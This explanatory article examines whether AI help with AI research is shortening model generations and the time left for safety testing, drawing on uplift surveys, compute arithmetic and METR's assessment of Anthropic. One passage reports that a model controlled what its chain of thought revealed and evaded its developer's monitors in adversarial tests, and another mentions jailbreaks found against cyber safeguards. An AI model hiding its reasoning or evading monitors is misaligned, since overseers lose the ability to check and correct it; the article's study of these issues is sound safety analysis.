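# AI-accelerated AI research and the time left for safety work between model generations

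## How frontier models are made and what counts as a generation

Large language models are computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write, reason and carry out tasks in other software. A frontier model is among the most generally capable of its time. The best-known developers of frontier models are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). These companies now use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

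AI help with AI research may bring new models sooner. If it does, testers, safety researchers and lawmakers will have less time with each model before a stronger one replaces it. This concern is hard to check, partly because "new model" can mean anything from a cheaper version of a recent product to a system so capable that the old safety tests no longer apply. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how developers make models.

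### From experiment to release

Anthropic divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee training, while researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. A typical experiment starts with an idea, such as a new way to filter the training text. Someone writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. One pass from idea to interpreted result is a research cycle. Some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so developers also do larger trial runs before committing to a final one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing use, says these are often called "derisking runs".

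Pretraining comes next. The model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (billions or trillions of numbers) to improve later predictions. This process repeats an enormous number of times and requires a huge amount of hardware. OpenAI's largest training run to date, for GPT-6 Astra (released on 3 September 2026), used more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

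Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into a usable assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning teaches OpenAI's reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. A developer can post-train the same base model more than once, so one expensive pretraining run can yield several products.

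Testers look for dangerous abilities, ways to talk the model out of its restrictions ("jailbreaks"), and misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. In that test, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a non-profit.

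A developer's own staff may work with a model well before the public sees it. This is called internal deployment, and it matters because that is when a model starts to help build its successors. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about their output with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not announce until 7 April. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, then restricted its use for an initial period before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

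Developers often release a model in steps. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. Training, testing and release can also overlap. Developers test checkpoints, saved copies of a model from partway through training, and OpenAI was still updating some of its alignment evaluations of Astra nearly three weeks after the release.

### Three kinds of compute

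In AI, "compute" means computing power or the amount of calculation it performs. Training compute usually means the calculation in the final run, which produces the named model. Experiment compute is what researchers use to test ideas. Most of the money goes to work other than the final run, although outsiders tend to focus on that run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of it. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending in order to list on the stock exchange. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Machines sit idle more during experiments than during a final run,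 so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual calculation than of the spending.

A bigger final training run is a poor marker of a new generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Yet OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

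Effective compute is an attempt to put hardware and ideas on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method gets the same result with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled, and a training run of the same size is equivalent to one three times as large using the old method. Experiments improve efficiency. Larger runs require more chips, power and money, and faster research does little to increase those in the short run.

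Suppose, using invented numbers, that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, and a developer that needs 81 times as much for its next generation waits two years. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency grows ninefold a year and effective compute grows 27-fold, but the wait falls by only a third, to 16 months.

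### Four intervals

AI development "speeding up" can mean that any of four lengths of time is getting shorter. The research cycle, as above, is the time from an idea to an interpreted result. The generation interval is the calendar time between successive model generations at the same developer. A generation is a step up in capability so large that nobody can assume earlier safety results still hold. The gap between public releases is what customers and journalists see. The evaluation window is the time testers have with a model before someone decides to use it or release it.

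Research cycles can shrink faster than generation intervals, partly because of the arithmetic of effective compute. A team may also use its faster cycles to make existing models cheaper, and a shortage of computing power can delay the final training run no matter how quickly new ideas come.

A company can release several models in quick succession without releasing a new flagship. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google had released four models in its faster, cheaper Flash line by early September 2026. Google had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship its chief executive had promised for June.

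A developer can also reach a new generation without releasing it. Anthropic at first judged Mythos too dangerous to release, as Nolan wrote in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), and the general public got a version only on 9 June, two months after the announcement. In August the technology columnist M. G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier as "sort of paused", at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI had been holding models back. OpenAI had also paused some development work, so part of the lull in releases reflected a real slowdown, but release dates alone could not have shown which part.

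Partly for this reason, METR has begun to specify the date its findings apply to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, released or not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

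The time available to evaluate a model before release can change even when the model's capabilities don't. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes how OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government wanted more time to assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July 2026, roughly two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government on the model's cyber risks. The extra time was of some use. In tests before the release, the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to find jailbreaks that worked across the model's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public launch. With Astra, OpenAI itself decided to slow the release to add safety testing. A model can also have a long evaluation window before release but a short one before internal use, which is when it begins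 to speed up research.

### Releases since 2023

The three companies have released too many models to list usefully, so the selection below covers the main steps and a sample of the variants between them.

| Date | Developer | Model | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Large |
| December 2023 | Google | Gemini 1.0 | First of its line |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | New flagship |
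| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | New reasoning model |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Large; Anthropic raised its safety level |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | New flagship, modest step |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | New flagship |
| February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Update |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations) | Large |
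| May 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Variant |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Update of Mythos Preview |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Update |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Large |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Update |
| Seven weeks to 18 November 2026 | Google | Four models, including Gemini 4 Carbon (28 October) and Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) | New flagship line; Neon a small gain over Carbon |
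| By 18 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Update |

The labels in the last column are judgements, and some are firmer than others. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* describes GPT-4 as a step change over GPT-3, but does not consider GPT-5 one over OpenAI's other recent models. There is a strong case for calling Astra a step change. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework, and OpenAI had to build new safeguards before its own staff could use it widely. OpenAI's president also called it a "generational leap", though this is weaker evidence because executives usually praise their products at launch.

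Whether Mythos Preview was an unusually big jump is more contested. The title of one online analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, sums up the case that it was. The writer Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put the model on the existing trend of an index combining 37 benchmarks. The dispute matters less for safety than it seems to, because a model that its developer at first thinks too dangerous to release has gone beyond what earlier safety results covered, whether or not it is on trend. A large step also doesn't have to come from AI assistance. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

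Variants come about in several ways. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the pair as an upgrade, with better results in coding and reasoning, up to 30% faster output and a lower price. Google built Gemini 3.5 Flash on Gemini 3 Flash, which it had built on Gemini 3 Pro, according to the model card cited in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*.

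Google released a burst of models of different kinds in the autumn of 2026. Neon came three weeks after Carbon and, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, performed slightly better and cost about 17% less per task. On a Google slide that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Neon scores 61 on the firm's index of general ability, Carbon scores 60, and Hydrogen, a model meant for speed and everyday coding, scores 54.

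Counting releases therefore overstates the pace of generations. Anthropic released models under four names in 2023, six in 2024, seven in 2025 and at least twelve in 2026 by 9 November, but six of those twelve names refer to only three models. OpenAI's total depends on which changes are counted. Its *Model Release Notes* have five entries for March 2026, but only one introduced a new top reasoning model. The others covered a small version of that model, two adjustments to an older model's answers, and a model retirement.

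Release counts can also understate progress, because small updates add up. Claude 3 Opus could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6, a minor revision by its name, could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. A developer that ships every few weeks may reach a new generation without an obvious launch, and a safety result from four updates ago may no longer hold. The table lists only two large steps at Anthropic, eleven months apart, and a single gap cannot show whether the time between large steps is shrinking.

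### The argument, link by link

The concern about lost time rests on a chain of five claims.

1. AI systems speed up the experiments through which developers find better ways to build models.
2. Faster experiments speed up progress in capability.
3. Faster progress brings each new generation sooner.
4. Safety work and institutions, from testing and supervision to research and law, do not speed up by the same factor.
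5. The amount of safety work done per generation therefore falls.

The chain does not depend on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors with no human work. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable. Each generation does, however, help develop the next by running experiments once it is deployed internally. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier. The article draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

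The fifth claim follows from the two before it, because safety work per generation is the rate of safety work times the generation interval. If the interval halves while AI tools make safety workers one and a half times as productive, each generation gets three quarters as much safety work as the last. For the amount to stay the same, safety work has to speed up by the same factor as the generations do.

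Even if safety work speeds up enough to offset the shorter time between generations, it may fall short, because a new model can need more of it. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its chain of thought reveals, and in some adversarial tests it evaded the company's monitors. Testers who had relied on reading the chain of thought now needed additional methods, and Astra had arrived eight weeks after the previous model.

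## How AI speeds up the experiment loop

The argument starts with the claim that AI shortens the research cycle. This is easy to show for some steps, such as coding, where a company can count the lines AI wrote. Measuring how much more research gets done as a result is much harder, and 2026 estimates of AI's effect on a researcher's output range from about 1.5 times to more than ten times.

### One cycle, step by step

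In each cycle, a researcher chooses a question that an experiment can answer, writes the code, runs it, fixes whatever breaks, works out what the results mean and decides what to try next.

People still choose most of the questions. In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic employee said in the spring of 2026 that humans have the ideas, and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. That September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI itself performs. By the company's own figure, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Epoch AI has a test of whether AI can take over AI research entirely, and the early evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D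 yet?* (Owen, 2026) suggests that it can't yet.

AI has taken over coding more completely than any other part of the experiment loop. Claude writes more than 80% of the lines merged into production, the shared software that Anthropic runs on. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The rate was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 when Claude could work for longer on its own. Elsewhere the same article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would make the rise since 2024 somewhat larger than eightfold. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than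 its quality. Many of its staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Agents (models that act on their own in other software) can then run the code and pass parts of the work to other agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

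AI can also make the experiment itself run faster. Anthropic gives each new model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make that code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The 52x figure doesn't apply to real training runs, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparisons between models, and between models and people, are more informative.

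METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on another training-speed task. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Fixed tasks may soon be unable to measure such gains. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

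Experiments often fail for mundane reasons, and AI has become good at finding them. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two to three days. Anthropic chose this example, so it may not be typical, but Claude has also improved on a broader measure. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, Claude scored the results itself, and the rate can also change when staff ask for different things.

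Interpreting results and choosing the next experiment call for judgement, which Anthropic has also tried to measure. It picked 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. Several Claude models saw the session only up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

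However, Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. In a control set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Given both results, a researcher who always followed the model would get the better step more often than not only if over two thirds of their own choices were detours, which seems unlikely for a competent researcher. The model is more useful as a second opinion once a session has stalled. Its rise from 51% to 64% took only five months.

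Judgement also seems to be a weak point outside AI companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Why faster coding is not enough

If AI speeds up some steps and leaves others alone, the slow steps come to set the pace. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. When a fraction p of the original time goes to a step that becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

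speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here 1 − p is the time that stays the same, and p / s is what remains of the faster step. In an invented ten-day cycle, the idea takes one day, coding takes four, running the experiment takes four and interpreting it takes one. If coding becomes ten times faster, its four days shrink to 0.4 and the cycle takes 6.4 days, a speedup of 1.56x. If coding took no time at all, six days would remain, so faster coding alone can't speed up the cycle by more than 1.67x.

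| Step | Days without AI | Days with coding 10x faster | Days with idea and interpretation also 2x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Running | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interpreting | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Speedup | 1x | 1.56x | 1.85x |

Once coding is ten times faster, making it a hundred times faster saves only about another nine hours. Halving the time spent forming the idea and interpreting the results saves a full day, so modest progress in research judgement can matter more than a large further gain in coding. Even if every human step took no time, the four days of running the experiment would limit the cycle's overall speedup to 2.5x, unless the experiment itself ran faster.

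Amdahl's law describes how long one experiment takes, but a researcher can also start a second experiment while the first is running. In the example, faster coding cuts hands-on work from six days to 2.4, so one person could keep two and a half times as many experiments going. This requires two and a half times the experiment compute, and someone has to review the results. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

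### Asking people how much AI helps

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work a researcher does in a given time. The easiest way to estimate it is to ask researchers. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

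People have misjudged whether AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR (2026) later followed up, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects in the first half of 2025, with AI allowed on a random selection of tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%.

The slowdown no longer applies, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker. METR's follow-up began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the newcomers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

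METR thinks these numbers are probably too low. Some developers would not take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Participants who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

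*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, offers some support for METR's explanation. It found a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. If AI helped more on tasks where developers expected it to help more, the tasks they held back would probably have raised the average speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed up work materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

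METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, all with help from AI, either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group had reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This figure compares the two models, so it leaves out any gain from using Opus 4.6 over working without AI. The task also had a clear goal that could be measured by run time, and models do unusually well on such tasks.

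Even people who judge their own speed correctly may overstate their uplift, because AI changes what they choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. The task went many times faster, but without AI the researcher wouldn't have bothered with it. METR (2026) sets this out as an ordering:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

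AI's speedup can be measured on old tasks, which fill a working day before AI is available, or on new tasks, which fill it afterwards. The gain in the value of the work lies between these two speedups, because people move towards tasks AI does quickly, and that shift is worth something but less than one would expect from the time saved.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about value were only 1.4x to 2x. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 result well, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed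 replied.

In its poll, Anthropic asked staff about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most dashboards, but respondents may not have kept to that definition. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions the "4x" figure, pointing out that it could mean several things. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, that AI is worth as much as having four times as many staff, or that AI is worth as much as having the existing staff do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Redwood calls the last of these serial labour acceleration. It is much the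 strongest claim, because a team of four rarely gets four times as much done as one person. On this definition, Redwood's best guess for Anthropic was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and it had low confidence in both.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's code output. Kwa used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which treats research as the product of two inputs:

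research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If AI multiplies code output by M and does nothing for other work, research output grows by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumed that β is one half, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.83, times the research. Each doubling of code adds about 41% to research output.

This is more than Amdahl's law seems to allow, since speeding up half the work can at most double the whole. But that limit applies only if each result needs a fixed amount of code. If that were true, code output could not have more than doubled either, because researchers could not have done the rest of the work fast enough to keep up. Code output rose eightfold, so either researchers have found worthwhile uses for much more code per result, or they are producing a lot of code that isn't worth much. Kwa's estimate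 depends on the first explanation.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift depends little on how easily extra code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time elsewhere, so an eightfold rise in code output means that AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the uplift is 2.75x. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time on it, so coding needs to be only about five times as productive, and the uplift is 2.91x. If AI helps more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, the range falls to 2.33–2.66x. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5x from coding agents alone, not counting any help with reading, planning or analysis.

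The weak point in this estimate is the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic, since AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middling value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2x. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level to 5.8 and then eight in three successive quarters, and AI was already writing most of the code in the first of them.

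Others at METR were not convinced. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, supposed that AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it has very little value. That leaves roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and in Rush's view the argument then no longer holds. Kwa's basic formula would convert 2.5 times the code into an uplift of 1.58x, almost exactly Redwood Research's guess. Redwood had earlier made a similar point, that engineers at companies where AI writes 90% of the code might be less than twice as productive because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Some of Anthropic's new code also goes into products, and that code may be valuable without advancing research.

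Rush's assumptions are no better supported than Kwa's, so the code figures are consistent with an uplift from about 1.5x to 3x in spring 2026. Anthropic could narrow this range by checking how many of the new lines it could delete without losing anything useful.

### Working backwards from model progress

By November a much higher estimate had appeared in Cotra's (2026) *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR had by then concluded that capability at Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to cause this. Larger training runs also drive progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Better algorithms require experiment compute as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour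 has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra put the current figure at perhaps 10x because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff were informally reporting a speedup of about 12x from the company's internal models.

The earlier doubts may have gone out of date, because Redwood's guess concerned Mythos Preview and Anthropic had stronger models by the autumn. Redwood's forecasts had also been low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

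Cotra's figure is also fragile, because the 12x is another self-report and the 10x depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to compute. Redwood Research considers it somewhat plausible that labour accounts for as much as 70% of algorithmic progress or as little as 30%. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of four to nine times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That range falls to between 2.7 and 4.8 times if labour's share is 70%, and rises to between 10 and 39 times if it is 30%.

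## How much faster model progress has become

METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, though the acceleration factor could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.9, depending on the analysis. This is the best outside evidence for the second claim in the chain, that faster experiments speed up progress in capability. Cotra's estimate of researcher uplift also starts from this finding.

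### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

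*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. A point on the index has no natural meaning, so METR compared how fast scores rose in two periods. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

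METR found that AECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, Anthropic would make roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. If each new generation scores a fixed number of points higher on the index than the last, the time between generations shrinks by the same factor of 1.9.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Time for a step that used to take a year |
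|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x | 6.3 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x | 4.3 to 8 months |
| Other ways to analyse the data | 1.1x to 2.9x | 4.1 to 10.9 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x | 8.6 months |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, which can be large. On Epoch AI's public index, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1, with an interval from 151.3 to 155.1. That 3.8-point range equals about three months of progress at the pace of the year to March 2026.

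The 1.1x to 2.9x range comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. When a model goes from 90% to 95% on a benchmark, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the last few tasks are than the rest. Most of METR's alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data alone don't show which is right. The problem gets worse as models approach full marks, which they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks.

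METR gave two possible reasons why the factor falls to 1.4x when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9x overstates the acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's trend is more reliable.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They said 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. Their judgement was based partly on evidence METR could not publish.

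### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, then without AI's help it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace. The guess applies to October 2026, not to the whole year covered by the 1.9x estimate. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025.

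The interviews suggest that AI might speed up progress by making ideas quicker to test. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they were trying far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

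AI seems to be speeding people up more than replacing them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" there.

### What Anthropic redacted

Most of METR's best evidence is missing from its report because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could list but not describe some of what it had seen, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. As Cotra points out, Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current acceleration, so outsiders can debate the index but not the 80% figure.

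Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Details that would let outsiders verify an acceleration may also let competitors copy it. But a company that decides which evidence to withhold can also shape what the public believes about how fast it is progressing.

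Seeing the full evidence would still have left some doubt. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR also can't vouch for how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, because Anthropic dropped a planned check of this midway through the study.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The difference between the versions matters partly because two is a threshold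 in Anthropic's safety policy.

### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the labour

Cotra's argument that researchers must have sped up far more than the models begins with effective compute. Since this is training compute times algorithmic efficiency, the growth rates of the two add up. Let s be the share of progress that used to come from growth in training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better software has to supply all of the extra progress. To make the total F times as fast, software progress must speed up by

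(F − s) / (1 − s)

If compute supplied a share s of past progress and its contribution stays the same, software progress must become (2 − s) / (1 − s) times as fast for overall progress to double. Suppose progress used to run at ten units a year, five from compute and five from software. Doubling it to twenty requires fifteen from software, three times as much as before. If compute had supplied only a third of progress, software would have to go 2.5 times as fast.

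Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour, and increasing it 2.5 times takes 6.25 times. Cotra widened the range for the software speedup to two to three times because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, so the range for labour is four to nine times.

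The same model can be run forwards, from an estimate of researcher uplift, u, to the overall pace:

overall pace = s + (1 − s) × √u

The table applies this to several estimates of uplift. The lowest covers only research engineering and comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written shortly before Mythos Preview was announced. The 2.5x is Kwa's central estimate.

| Researcher uplift | Basis | Overall pace if compute supplied half of progress | Overall pace if compute supplied a third |
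|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Research engineering, early 2026 | 1.13x | 1.18x |
| 2.5x | Code output, spring 2026 | 1.29x | 1.39x |
| 4x | Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | 1.5x | 1.67x |
| 9x | Top of Cotra's initial range | 2x | 2.33x |
| 12x | Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 2.23x | 2.64x |

On this model, none of the estimates from the first half of 2026 is large enough for AI to have doubled Anthropic's pace by then. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at first. If AI is now responsible for most of a doubling, uplift must therefore have grown a great deal by October. The 12x figure would be enough, but it comes from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

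The required uplift is much smaller if Anthropic's true acceleration is closer to the 1.4x that METR found with all developers included. Software then has to progress only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour to speed up by 2.6 to 3.2 times. That is close to Kwa's estimate, so someone can consistently find 2.5x believable and 9x absurd, provided they also think 1.9x is too high.

The 9x figure depends on several assumptions. One is that AI caused the whole acceleration. If the pace would have reached 1.2x without AI, as METR's 80% implies, software progress would have reached 1.4 times its old rate. AI would then account only for the rise from 1.4 to 3 times the old rate, which requires an uplift of about 4.6x.

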